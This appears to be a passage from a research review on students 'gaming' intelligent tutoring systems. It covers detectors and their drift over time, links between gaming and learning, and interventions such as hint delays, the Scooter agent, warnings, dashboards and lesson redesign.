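p is the probability that the detector flags an action, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of a flag. "Practice" counts how many problems in that format the student has already met. The two products let knowledge and practice matter more in some formats than in others. Together, the terms other than θ give the normal rate of flags for a student with that pre-test score, on that format, at that point in the course. θ measures how far this student departs from normal. A gaming tendency of 1 is average, and a tendency of 2 means that the odds of a flag are twice the normal level.

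Take two students whom the detector flags equally often. Ana has worked mostly on menus, where flags are common, and Ben mostly on tables.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Normal share for the same tasks | 20% | 5% |
| Student's odds of a flag | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Normal odds | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 |
| Gaming tendency | 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1 | 0.25 ÷ 0.053 = 4.75 |

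The raw count treats them alike. The corrected model finds nothing unusual about Ana and a great deal that is unusual about Ben. (The real model estimates all the students at once and pulls each one's figure towards the average, most strongly when it has few actions to go on, so Ben's would come out somewhat lower.)

The formats differed as much in the fitted model as in this example. The baseline for text tasks is −2.09, and menus add 1.12, for a total of −0.97, or odds of 0.38. So the detector would flag a completely average student on about 27% of menu actions. The same calculation gives 12% for flipped menus, 11% for text and 3% for tables.

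On tables, flags were more common at first and fell quickly with practice, perhaps because the tables came without instructions. In a column headed "Show your work", the tutor accepted 3*5 + 10 but marked 15 + 10 wrong, and a student could hardly know that without trying. Students with low pre-test scores were also flagged more often on the menus.

In a fuller 2023 account of the work, Huang and colleagues describe one student with many flags, a low gaming tendency and a high learning gain. On a menu problem about the expression (3/5)x + 50, the student answered the two easiest parts first and got them right. The student then made two wrong choices on the hardest part, after 17 and 8 seconds, and two more on another part, after 11 and 12 seconds. After a further 9 seconds, the student moved the last choice to a different line, where it was correct. The detector flagged the last five of these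 seven actions. Those five actions look more like elimination than blind guessing, and the pauses suggest thought. The researchers chose this case because it was so clear, so it can't show how common such students are.

### Nine comparisons with learning

The researchers then tested the corrected model in two more experiments, with 222 students in spring 2020 and 99 in autumn 2021. In each experiment, they looked at the original version, the redesigned version and both together. The figures below are correlations with learning gain, with p-values in brackets. The correlations should be negative if the model is a valid measure of gaming.

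| Experiment and version | Raw share of flags | Gaming tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, both | −0.02 (0.86) | −0.18 (0.04) |
| 2019, original | 0.14 (0.25) | −0.02 (0.86) |
| 2019, redesigned | −0.29 (0.02) | −0.41 (<0.01) |
| 2020, both | −0.04 (0.55) | −0.20 (<0.01) |
| 2020, original | 0.16 (0.10) | −0.19 (0.05) |
| 2020, redesigned | −0.13 (0.17) | −0.21 (0.02) |
| 2021, both | −0.29 (<0.01) | −0.36 (<0.01) |
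| 2021, original | 0.00 (0.98) | −0.20 (0.18) |
| 2021, redesigned | −0.52 (<0.01) | −0.48 (<0.01) |

The correction made the relation more negative in eight of the nine comparisons, and all nine corrected figures are below zero. The 2019 rows deserve the least weight, because the researchers had added terms to the model until it correlated with learning in that data. The 2020 and 2021 rows are a fairer test, because the form of the model was fixed by then. Each "both" row pools the two rows beneath it, so the nine comparisons cover six separate groups of students.

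Even where the relation holds, it is modest. A correlation of −0.20 means gaming tendency accounts for about 4% of the variation in how students rank on learning. That might be enough to compare two versions of a tutor, but it is a weak basis for judging a particular student.

The model also assumes that whatever most students do on a task is acceptable. The researchers argue that flagged actions are a minority everywhere (under 20% on average in their data), so the usual rate on a task probably reflects ordinary behaviour. But a menu could be so badly designed that nearly everybody guesses and nobody learns from it. The corrected model would then give the guessers a normal tendency to game, and the one student who worked through the menu honestly a below-average one.

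In the original version of the tutor the corrected model still did poorly, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the 13 patterns themselves were the problem. For each format, they checked whether students who more often matched a pattern learned more or less. Eight of the 12 patterns that occurred were associated with better learning on some formats and worse learning on others. This is weak evidence, because only three of the 35 correlations passed even the lenient 10% threshold, and chance alone would produce three or four. When the researchers dropped each pattern from the formats where it was associated with better learning, the correlation for the original version in 2019 improved from −0.02 to −0.23. Some improvement was almost certain, because they had used the same students' results to decide which patterns to drop.

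### Does gaming come from the student or the lesson?

In the 2020 experiment, menu tasks made up 31% of the actions in the original version and only 6% in the redesigned one. The raw share of flags was nine percentage points lower there, but gaming tendencies were about the same. Huang and colleagues regard the raw result as biased, which it is if the question is whether the redesign changed the students. But a designer who only wants less guessing might reasonably conclude that removing menus had worked.

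Researchers have long disagreed about whether gaming depends more on the student or the lesson. They first supposed that it came from students' lasting goals and attitudes. In *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues report evidence that the lesson matters more. In a middle-school tutor, the lesson explained 55% of the variance in gaming and the student explained 16%. In an algebra tutor, each explained 18%, but the lesson did so with fewer categories (21 lessons, compared with 58 students).

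The group then looked for lesson features associated with gaming. It described about 20 algebra lessons by 79 features, such as the reading level of the hints and the number of choices in a menu, and used a detector to label about 1.2 million actions. Students gamed more where the hints referred to abstract principles, where the toolbar icons were hard to understand, and where one problem used the same number for two different things. They gamed less where the problems included some text that wasn't strictly mathematical. A cluster of eight such features explained 29% of the variance in gaming. Adding two more, an unclear starting point and whether the lesson used an equation solver, raised this to 56%.

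The 56% refers only to differences between lessons in their average rate of gaming, not to differences between students. With 79 features to choose from and only about 20 lessons, some combination would have fitted fairly well by chance. The general finding that students game more in confusing lessons is more believable than the exact number.

Muldner and colleagues (2011), in *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*, came to the opposite conclusion. In six college physics classes that used a tutor called Andes for homework and test preparation, they found that the student predicted gaming better than the problem did. Surprised, they repeated the analysis on high-school data from an algebra tutor and got the same result. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, students alone explained 50% of the variance, problems alone 19%, and the two together 61%.

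The two results are less contradictory than they look, because one group compared variation between students with variation between lessons, and the other compared it with variation between single problems. Problems within a tutor tend to share an interface and a style of hint, which means that much of what makes a lesson confusing hardly varies from one problem to the next. A factor that hardly varies can explain little of the variance, even if it strongly affects every student. College students doing homework may also differ more in their habits than pupils supervised by a teacher. Each percentage depends on how different the students and the tasks were in that data, so neither measures how much of gaming is due to the person in general.

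Students do seem to carry some tendency to game from one lesson to another. When Baker and colleagues observed the same students in a scatterplot lesson and a geometry lesson, those who gamed more in one tended to game more in the other, though the correlation was only 0.22. Huang and colleagues randomly divided each student's work by format, so that one half might hold menus and text and the other tables and flipped menus. A high raw share of flags in one half did not predict a high share in the other, and in the 2019 data the correlation was slightly negative. Gaming tendencies, which are corrected for format, correlated positively between the halves in all three experiments. When the researchers divided the work by date instead, both halves had a similar mix of formats, and the raw shares correlated more strongly than the corrected tendencies did.

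It is harder to say which of the students' own traits contribute to gaming. If gaming tendency reflected a wish to avoid learning mathematics, we would expect it to be higher among students who found the subject dull or useless. Huang and colleagues asked students about both at the start of each experiment. Interest in mathematics had no clear relation to gaming tendency in any experiment, and perceived usefulness was related to it only in 2021. Confidence had the most consistent relation. In the redesigned version, it correlated negatively with gaming tendency in all three years (−0.26, −0.18 and −0.32), meaning that students who thought they were bad at mathematics tended to game more than normal. No such relation appeared in the original version.

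An earlier study by Steven Dang and Kenneth Koedinger found strong links between gaming and several kinds of motivation, even after correcting for the part of the course. The algebra survey was short and not designed to explain gaming, so it may have missed motives that matter. Still, on this evidence, a high gaming tendency may indicate discouragement as easily as indifference.

### What students say while they game

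Having students talk as they work is a more direct way to learn what they are thinking. In the chemistry study behind *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, ten students did this, and a researcher prompted any who fell silent for more than five seconds. The researchers then matched the speech by time to the 117 clips, 39 of which coders had labelled as gaming.

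Students talked more while gaming, which suggests they weren't simply disengaged. They averaged 105 words per gaming clip, compared with 74 in other clips. Some of that gap arose because talkative students gamed more, but the same student still used about 18% more words while gaming.

The researchers also sorted the speech into four kinds of activity, taken from a theory of how students manage their own learning.

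| Activity in the clip | Gaming | Not gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information, such as reading a hint | 46% | 24% |
| Planning the next steps | 21% | 27% |
| Carrying out a step | 46% | 51% |
| Noticing an error | 26% | 19% |

The order of students' steps also differed. Outside gaming, students more often stated a plan and then acted on it, for example saying they had to multiply by Avogadro's number and then doing so. While gaming, they more often read out a hint and acted on it at once. One student read a hint that gave a molecular weight, wondered aloud what it meant, and entered the figure to see what would happen. The researchers conclude that gaming students still direct their own work, but do it badly, by reacting to the tutor instead of planning. The researchers adopt an earlier description of gaming as "self-regulated non-learning".

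That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Reading a hint aloud counts as speech, and a student who clicks through hints has more text to read, so some of the extra words may have been the tutor's. The statistical model for word counts also assumes far less variation between clips than real speech usually has, which makes the 18% look more certain than it is.

The finding on planning is weaker still. It rests on about 8 of 39 gaming clips and 21 of 78 others, yet the published margin of error around the odds ratio runs only from 0.54 to 0.55. A sample this small can't give such a precise estimate, so the calculation is probably wrong. The figures for noticing errors have the same problem. The increase in taking in information has a believably wide margin of error and is the safest of the four results.

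All ten participants were volunteers at university, most of them undergraduates, and they rated their own skill in this kind of chemistry at 3.4 out of 5 on average. A twelve-year-old who wants the lesson to end might sound quite different, and might guess less freely with a researcher listening. None of the four categories covered students' goals. The transcript doesn't show whether the student who typed in the molecular weight to see what would happen was trying to understand the hint or to get past the step.

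## Do detectors still work with new students, new tutors and later years?

Labelling is slow, so developers would like to label one set of logs and use the resulting detector everywhere. For most of the scores so far, researchers trained a detector on some students or clips and tested it on others from the same lesson, school year and version of the tutor. This can reveal whether the detector has only memorised its examples, but not how well it will work with next year's class, another lesson or redesigned hints.

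### New students, then a new lesson

In 2005 Baker and colleagues tested their detector of harmful gaming on new students and new tutors separately. They began with two successive year groups at the same middle schools near Pittsburgh. They had seen students teach each other new ways to game, so they had some reason to expect the detector to do worse on a different year group, which might game differently. The figures below are AUCs for telling harmful gamers from students whom nobody had seen gaming.

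| Trained on | Tested on 2003 students | Tested on 2004 students |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 students | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 2004 students | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Both years | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Each detector did worse with the other year's students but stayed well above chance. The ability to tell harmful gamers from harmless ones transferred less well. The 2003 detector did this almost perfectly in its own classes (0.96) but scored only 0.69 with the 2004 students, barely distinguishable from chance.

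The second change was to a geometry lesson on the surface area of solids, which the 2004 students had also used in the same mathematics course. The detector trained on the scatterplot lesson scored 0.92 on that lesson and 0.55 on geometry. A detector trained on geometry scored 0.80 on geometry and 0.53 on scatterplots. Neither was significantly better than guessing on the lesson it wasn't trained on.

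Yet the observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons. In both, the signs of gaming in the logs were mostly errors and quick, repeated actions. In geometry, for example, gamers made several very brief help requests in a row. But the six features most useful in the scatterplot lesson had an average correlation of only 0.06 with gaming in geometry, and the geometry features averaged only 0.09 with gaming in the scatterplot lesson. The scatterplot lesson used a wider variety of menus and boxes and took students through the steps in a more fixed order. Baker and colleagues suspected that such differences change the fine detail of the log, which their detector relied on, even when the student's strategy is the same.

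A detector trained on both lessons together had respectable scores on both, 0.82 for scatterplots and 0.77 for geometry. But it scored 0.54 on the 2003 students' scatterplot work. A detector trained only on the 2004 scatterplot data had scored 0.77 on those same students, so adding the geometry lesson made the detector worse on a new class.

In *Generalizing Detection of Gaming the System Across a Tutoring Curriculum*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2006) reported that detectors could transfer to new lessons without retraining, and that training on several lessons helped more than the extra data alone could explain. This is probably because a model trained on many lessons has to rely more on clues they share, while a model trained on two can use separate clues for each. By 2008 the group had a detector that transferred to both new students and new lessons.

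### A different tutor

Moving to another tutor changes the interface, the hints and the problem format at once. Paquette and colleagues took the 13 expert patterns and the three hybrid detectors, all developed on Cognitive Tutor Algebra, and applied them unchanged to two other systems. These were the scatterplot lesson, which runs on the same platform as the algebra tutor, and ASSISTments, which uses a different problem format.

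The table gives kappa. The scatterplot column has two values because two experts labelled those clips. For ASSISTments, "all lengths" is the sample that kept the system's many very short clips, "longer" is the sample of clips with at least four actions, and "combined" pools the two.

| Detector | Algebra | Scatterplot | ASSISTments, all lengths | ASSISTments, longer | ASSISTments, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
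| 13 expert patterns | 0.330 | 0.459, 0.479 | 0.228 | 0.240 | 0.256 |
| Hybrid, mostly patterns | 0.477 | 0.440, 0.438 | 0.075 | 0.285 | 0.248 |
| Hybrid, counts only | 0.332 | 0.345, 0.360 | 0.124 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Hybrid, both combined | 0.457 | 0.430, 0.427 | 0.121 | 0.246 | 0.235 |

The expert patterns did better on the scatterplot lesson than on algebra, where they were developed, even though they came from one expert and two others had labelled the scatterplot clips. The coders, the lesson and the rules for cutting clips had all changed together, so this result doesn't show that the patterns suit scatterplots better than algebra. The scatterplot clips may have been easier to judge.

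The combined hybrid's kappa appears to drop slightly on the scatterplot lesson, from 0.457 to about 0.43. But its kappa on the held-back algebra clips was only 0.376, so by that measure it too did better on the scatterplot lesson.

ASSISTments was harder for every detector. The expert patterns were the most consistent, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.26 whichever clips the researchers used. That is better than the 2006 detector built specially for ASSISTments (0.181) but worse than the 2013 one (0.370). The learned hybrids did poorly on the sample with all clip lengths, which is the closest to the data a detector would process in real use.

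The AUCs show that the hybrids failed in two different ways. On that sample, the combined hybrid had an AUC of 0.892, almost the same as in algebra (0.901), although its kappa had fallen sharply. It still ranked gaming clips above most of the others, but its cut-off for calling a clip gaming was probably in the wrong place. A developer could fix that by labelling some local clips and moving the cut-off. The hybrid that relied mostly on patterns had an AUC of only 0.565, so its ranking was little better than chance. Its patterns describe sequences of actions, and most ASSISTments clips are too short to contain one. Both AUCs are rough estimates because the sample included only 18 gaming clips.

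Paquette and colleagues suspected that machine learning had fitted the hybrids too closely to the algebra tutor. The expert's rules had been less accurate on that tutor but depended less on its particular features. Pinto and Paquette summarise a later comparison of how often the 13 patterns occurred in different settings. Differences in gaming were more strongly associated with the learning environment than with the student population. This fits the 2005 results, where moving to a new class worsened detection much less than moving to a new lesson.

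Because the expert patterns had transferred best, the researchers made them available to other developers. *A System-General Model for the Detection of Gaming the System Behavior* (Paquette, Baker and Moskal, 2018) describes a free version that checks every five actions and works with any tutor built with a common set of authoring tools. Researchers can also run it on old logs from many other systems, but Paquette and colleagues warn that nobody has validated it beyond Cognitive Tutors, tutors made with those tools, and ASSISTments. Even for these systems, transfer has meant that the detector agrees with human coders. Despite such agreement, the raw flags were unrelated to learning in Huang and colleagues' first experiment.

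### The same tutor sixteen years later

A detector can also fail on the tutor it was built for, because the tutor changes over time. Levin, Baker and colleagues call this "detector rot" in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (2022). They trained detectors on Cognitive Tutor logs from 2005 and tested them on logs from 2021, after the company had renamed the tutor MATHia.

The old data had 18,737 labelled clips. For the new data, two coders first labelled 60 text replays to check their agreement (kappa 0.62), and one then labelled 600 clips. Six could not be classified, and 31 of the remaining 594 showed gaming. The rate of gaming was nearly the same in the old data (5.5%) and the new data (5.2%).

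The researchers described each clip by 17 features of the student's actions, such as how long an action took and how the tutor marked it. They summarised each feature in nine ways, including its average and its maximum over the clip, which made 153 inputs. They then compared four learning methods:

- a decision tree, which asks one series of yes-or-no questions and is closest to the detector that researchers had originally built on this data
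- a random forest, which combines the verdicts of many trees
- XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it
- a neural network.

For the tests within one period, they held out a quarter of the students at a time. The table gives AUCs.

| Method | Trained and tested on 2005 | Trained and tested on 2021 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
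| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.929 | 0.509 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.921 | 0.333 |
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.716 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.879 | 0.398 |

(The paper's text swaps some of the figures for the random forest. These come from its table of results.)

Anyone choosing a detector from the first column would have picked the random forest, with XGBoost a close second. But on the 2021 logs, the random forest did no better than chance, and XGBoost did worse. Given one gaming clip and one non-gaming clip, XGBoost ranked the non-gaming clip as more likely to be gaming two times out of three.

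Each figure in the last column is based on only 31 gaming clips, so it has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The gap between the decision tree and the other methods is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the tree kept its accuracy, because its true AUC on the new logs could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.82. Halving that margin would require roughly four times as many labelled clips.

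### Why the better model failed

Several of the detector's inputs had changed meaning by 2021. In 2005, the tutor treated a hint request on the first attempt at a step as a wrong answer and lowered its estimate of the student's skill. By 2021, only a request for the bottom-out hint counted as wrong. The company had also added a delay of a few seconds between hints, partly to discourage students from rushing to the last one. The same student behavior would therefore produce different timings and a different skill estimate in the logs.

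The list of errors that the tutor recognises had changed too. A recognised error often reflects a misconception, while an unrecognised one is more likely to be a guess. The XGBoost model trained on the old data relied heavily on this distinction and on other features of the tutor's marking. The XGBoost model trained on the new data relied more on time and on repeated actions on the same step.

A useful clue can become misleading as a tutor changes. Suppose a detector relies on one sign, a run of unrecognised errors, and each year has 1,000 clips, 50 of which show gaming. By the second year, the developers have added many common guesses to the list of recognised errors. They have also written new problems, on which students make honest mistakes that aren't yet on the list.

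| | Gaming clips with the sign | Other clips with the sign | Share gaming, with the sign | Share gaming, without it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30 ÷ 125 = 24% | 20 ÷ 875 = 2% | 0.75 |
| Later year | 5 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 5 ÷ 195 = 3% | 45 ÷ 805 = 6% | 0.45 |

In the first year, gaming is about ten times as likely when the sign is present. In the later year it is less likely when the sign is present, so a detector that still counts the sign as evidence of gaming ranks clips in the wrong order. Testing on held-out students from the first year would not reveal the problem, because the sign works just as well for them. A model that uses such a sign more efficiently scores better on those students, but its performance drops more when the sign's relationship to gaming changes.

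Statisticians distinguish this from two milder kinds of change. Write X for what the log records and Y for whether the student is gaming:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Students meet more menus, say, but a given log means what it always did.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. More students game, in the same ways as before.
- Concept drift: P(Y | X) changes. The same log now means something else.

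Concept drift does the most damage because P(Y | X) is exactly what a detector tries to learn.

The decision tree trained on the old data used a wider range of features, including whether the student was trying a step for the first time. Levin and colleagues suggest that it also benefited from relying on whether answers were correct, which means the same in any version of the tutor. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The interface, content and students had all changed over the 16 years, and the study can't show which change reduced performance.

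### Tests that hold out more than students

To test whether a design change makes a detector less accurate, Levin and colleagues propose labelling clips from just before and just after the change. If accuracy drops, the redesign is the likely cause, because the students and their teachers will have changed little in that time. The natural test for a detector that will be used for years is to train it on data from one year and test it on data from later years.

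Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, ran that kind of test on models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. These models use logs similar to those used by gaming detectors, though they don't detect gaming. The data covered five school years, from 2019–20 to 2023–24. Because some years had far more data than others, the researchers drew ten samples of 50,000 completed assignments from each year. They trained each model on one sample, tested it on the other nine from the same year to get a baseline, and then tested it on samples from every later year.

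All the models got worse with age. Bayesian knowledge tracing, the simple method that Cognitive Tutors use to estimate skills, lost about 0.03 of AUC over four years. The model that scored best within its own year lost about 0.17. It was a neural network with an attention mechanism, which lets a model give weight to any of a student's earlier answers, however long ago. The straight lines that the researchers fitted to the results show when the two models change places, with t as the number of years since training:

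attention model: AUC = 0.921 − 0.049t

Bayesian knowledge tracing: AUC = 0.842 − 0.010t

The lines cross at t = 0.079 ÷ 0.039, or about two years, so the attention model is the better choice until then and the simple model is better afterwards.

Levin and colleagues had suggested that more advanced models may generally lose accuracy faster over time. Lee and colleagues found that model size alone doesn't explain the faster decline, since a second attention model with about 263,000 parameters declined faster than an older kind of neural network with 734,000. They suspect the attention mechanism, because it can learn patterns that stretch over months, and those patterns depend on the order in which that year's curriculum taught the skills. They did not test this directly.

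They advise using complex models where data is plentiful and someone will refit them every two or three years. Refitting is easy for a model that predicts answers, since the log already records which answers were right. A gaming detector needs new human labels each time, so developers seldom refit one. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (2026) reports that researchers who predict students' performance also rarely update their models from one year group to the next. The study tests a compromise, which is to start with what a model learned from an earlier year group and revise it using the new group's data.

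A gaming detector may need only a modest amount of new labelling. In the 2022 study, a random forest trained on about 450 new clips at a time reached an AUC of 0.929 on students it had not seen, while the decision tree trained on all 18,737 old clips reached 0.716. But the 0.929 is based on 31 gaming clips and on held-out students from the same period. The same kind of test had made the random forest look like the best choice on the 2005 data.

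## What happens when the tutor acts on the verdict?

Researchers built detectors mainly so that a tutor could respond to gaming during the lesson. Some responses depend on a verdict about a particular student, while others, such as making everybody wait for hints, need no detector. Both kinds are meant to help students learn more, but most trials have measured whether students gamed less, and fewer have measured learning.

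### Making students wait for hints

The simplest way to discourage hint abuse is to delay the hints. By 2005 Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools already delayed the bottom-out hint, but Murray and VanLehn knew of no research on whether such delays worked. In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* (2005), they tested one in a calculus tutor. Sixty students who were new to the material read a printed tutorial, took a 28-question test, worked through the same five problems in the tutor and then took a matching test.

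The researchers randomly assigned 27 of the students to a version that discouraged requests for help. They asked these students to request hints only if they really needed them, warned them of a "substantial delay", and made them wait ten seconds for each hint. The other 33 heard nothing about help and got their hints immediately.

The discouraged students asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times in the other group. Overall, though, they learned no more. This is surprising, because in both groups the students who asked for less help scored higher on the final test, even after the researchers allowed for pre-test scores. If asking for help had caused the low scores, cutting requests by two thirds should have raised them. More probably, students who found calculus hard asked for more help and also scored lower. (With only 60 students, the experiment could have missed a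 small benefit.)

Weaker students may have been an exception. Among the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores, the half discouraged from gaming gained 4.9 marks out of 28, and the other half gained 1.8. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

The experiment is now best known for a workaround that the researchers mentioned briefly at the end. The calculus tutor also offered unrequested help about half the times a student selected a step or made an error. Some students repeatedly selected a step and cancelled it until this help appeared. Li, Zou and colleagues write in *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System* that the delay "simply led students to find an alternate strategy". Baker draws a similar lesson about delays in general in *Closing the Loop*. But Murray and VanLehn saw only "a few instances", and suggested only that discouraging requests may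 have provoked them. The workaround also depended on unrequested help, which many tutors don't give. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that most students get round a delay, though it shows that some can.

A more certain drawback of a delay is that everyone who asks for a hint has to wait. Li and colleagues point out that, under Aleven's rules for using help well, a student who has no idea how to begin should ask immediately. A delay makes that student wait as long as one who is clicking through hints to reach the answer.

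MATHia, the later Cognitive Tutor, reduces this cost by combining its short delays between hints with a change in how hints count. The first hint, which usually restates the goal of the step, comes without a wait. Levin and colleagues describe how the estimate of a student's skill now depends on how far the student went through the hints before answering correctly:

| Hints seen before the right answer | Skill estimate in 2005 | Skill estimate in 2021 |
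|---|---|---|
| None | Rises | Rises |
| First hint only | Falls | Rises as if there had been no hint |
| Middle hints | Falls | Stays the same |
| Bottom-out hint | Falls | Falls |

Under the old rule, a student who opened the first hint lost the credit for that step, so clicking on to the answer carried no further penalty. The new rule gives students a reason to stop early, because those who go on to the bottom-out hint will need more problems to reach the 95% threshold.

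This design is sensible, but nobody has isolated its effect. Coders found gaming about as often in the 2021 clips as in the 2005 ones, so there is no sign of a large fall. But much else changed between those years, and the 2021 rate could easily be off by two percentage points.

### Scooter and the extra exercises

Ryan Baker's group added an animated dog called Scooter to a Cognitive Tutor to target students whom the detector had flagged. Scooter looked pleased when a student worked properly and displeased when the student gamed. He also set extra exercises on the material that the student had skipped by gaming. The group wanted to teach gamers what they had missed while leaving everybody else largely alone.

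In *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2006) compared 51 students who had Scooter with 51 who did not. They randomly assigned the lesson in which each student would have Scooter. Observers saw 17 students (33%) gaming without Scooter and 9 (18%) with it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so the result only suggests that Scooter reduces gaming.

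Students with Scooter did not learn more overall. But the scores of those who received the most extra exercises rose by 46 points between the pre-test and the post-test, considerably more than gamers had gained without Scooter or in earlier studies. In the 2004 classroom study, for example, frequent gamers gained 36 points.

Random assignment makes the 51 students with Scooter comparable to the 51 without. But the detector chose which students got the most exercises based on their behaviour, so these students may have differed from other gamers in ways that affected how much they learned. They may also have started with lower scores, and a student who starts at 10% has room to gain 46 points while one who starts at 60% does not. Comparing them with gamers from an earlier year adds differences in classes and teachers. To find out whether the exercises worked, researchers would have to give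 them to a random half of a group of students whom the detector had flagged equally often.

The exercises may have worked despite the lack of an overall gain. If only a few students received many exercises, even a large benefit to them would barely have changed the average for all 51.

The experiment found no effect linked to Scooter's anger, and a later study in the Philippines also suggests that his expressions mattered little. *The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* (Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, 2012) found that students liked Scooter, but were bored, confused or absorbed in the work about as often with him as without him. *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors* (Rodrigo and Beck, 2016) looked at 116 students in a Philippine city and found that Scooter had no effect on wheel-spinning, or getting stuck. According to an earlier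 paper with the same title, 64 of these students had been randomly assigned to Scooter.

Later papers have overstated the 2006 result. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, write that Scooter significantly reduced gaming and improved learning compared with the control group, and Rodrigo and colleagues also say it improved learning outcomes. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups supports neither claim. Li and colleagues write that systems of this kind never spread widely. They suspect that students found them intrusive, or that writing extra exercises for a whole year's lessons was too much work.

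### Pop-up warnings

Warnings take much less work to write than exercises. In *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Walonoski and Heffernan added two warnings to ASSISTments, one about guessing and one about hints, both worded to avoid accusing the student. Three wrong answers in a row on a step counted as guessing, and asking for the bottom-out hint counted as hint abuse. Once a student had done either on three steps, the matching warning appeared at the next answer or hint request. The count dropped by one for each whole problem the student finished without doing it again.

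These rules flagged many students. In Walonoski's thesis, 31% of the students who had the warnings switched on received at least one about guessing, and 19% at least one about hints. The year before, observers had seen only about 6% of students gaming. The observers will have missed some, but the rules probably also flagged many students who couldn't do the step.

Walonoski and Heffernan concluded that students mostly ignored the warnings. The next logged action was another hint request after 88% of the 1,664 hint warnings, and another answer after about 92% of the 2,262 guessing warnings. 55% of those answers were wrong.

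The figures probably make the warnings look less effective than they were. A hint warning appeared when a student asked for a hint, yet the log never has a hint request immediately before one. The request that triggered the warning therefore seems to have been logged just after it, where the analysis counted it as a sign that the student had ignored the warning. The guessing warnings have the same problem. Also, a student who has just read a warning about guessing can reasonably think for a while and then enter an answer, and 45% of the answers were right. The study provides no good evidence that warnings work and only weak evidence that they fail.

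### Showing the behaviour to student and teacher

Walonoski and Heffernan had more hope for a third device, a timeline of the student's actions that stayed on the screen. Each action appeared as a coloured dot, green for a right answer, yellow for a hint and red for a wrong answer or a bottom-out hint. Right answers were near the top and bottom-out hints at the bottom, so hint abuse made a row of yellow dots, then a drop to red and a jump back up to green. The researchers hoped that students would behave better if they knew a passing teacher could see the pattern. The tutor worked as before, so they also hoped that students would have nothing new to exploit.

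A long run of red dots on the display can mean that a student is gaming the tutor by guessing or is honestly confused. The researchers point out that a teacher should probably go over in either case, so the display doesn't need to distinguish between the two. A false alarm then leads only to a short conversation, in which the student can explain what happened.

Teachers liked it. Eight of the ten who answered a survey expected it to reduce off-task behaviour, and some asked to have it switched on in their classes, so the classes with the display were no longer a fair match for those without it. The researchers therefore switched the settings partway through, removing the display and the warnings from one group and giving them to another. The scores below count gaming per day under the same simple rules that triggered the warnings.

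| Group | Students | Before the switch | After the switch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools on, then off | 70 | 3.62 | 0.80 | 78% |
| Tools off, then on | 57 | 6.24 | 1.78 | 71% |

Gaming fell by 4.5 points where the researchers had turned the tools on and by 2.8 points where they had taken them away (p = 0.08). The researchers stressed this difference, but the group given the tools had started with much more gaming, so gaming fell by a slightly smaller proportion there.

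The fall happened in both groups, so something other than the tools must explain most of it. The scores after the switch come from about one session per student, typically half an hour long, while the earlier ones cover two to four days. The researchers suggest that students who had learned to behave might also have kept it up once the display was gone, but this can't explain why the other group improved too. The warnings and the display went on and off together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

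Being watched may not have a lasting effect. Baker recalls that when a teacher told a student to stop gaming, the student typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Vanacore and colleagues know of one other test of such a display, from 2020, which also reported less gaming. Neither study measured learning. Vanacore and colleagues also warn that students who game a tutor might learn to game the display.

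### Making gaming less worthwhile

Baker later called the earlier interventions "often disruptive" and turned to changing the lessons instead, because students game more in confusing ones. Redesign is appealing because it doesn't require judging students, but it can be hard to evaluate. Huang and colleagues found that their redesigned algebra tutor had fewer flagged actions, but its students were as prone to gaming as before.

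Li and colleagues redesigned Kupei, a system that Chinese students use in after-school centres. Students gamed it in two ways. Some opened a set of problems, left to find the answers elsewhere, and came back within ten minutes to type them in. Others entered random answers until the system ran out of problems and repeated old ones, whose answers they could look up in their history. The designers kept the history because many students used it for honest revision, and because the designers expected gamers to switch to the other method if it were removed.

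They made three changes at once:

- Students could do no more than three sets of five problems on a topic in a day, and then had to leave it for 36 hours.
- After a poor result, a message told them that this was the day's last chance to practise the topic.
- Those who had answered too fast and not mastered the topic had to go through a video or notes.

The researchers compared the 15 days before the change with the 15 days after it, for 343 students in mathematics and 345 in English. The table gives the average frequency of gaming per student.

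| Type of gaming | Maths before | Maths after | English before | English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving to find answers | 0.085 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Exhausting the problems | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Both | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.211 | 0.157 |

Leaving to find answers became clearly less common in both subjects. The other method of gaming fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.51 in maths and 0.15 in English). That method had made up most of the gaming in English, so most of the gaming in that subject remained.

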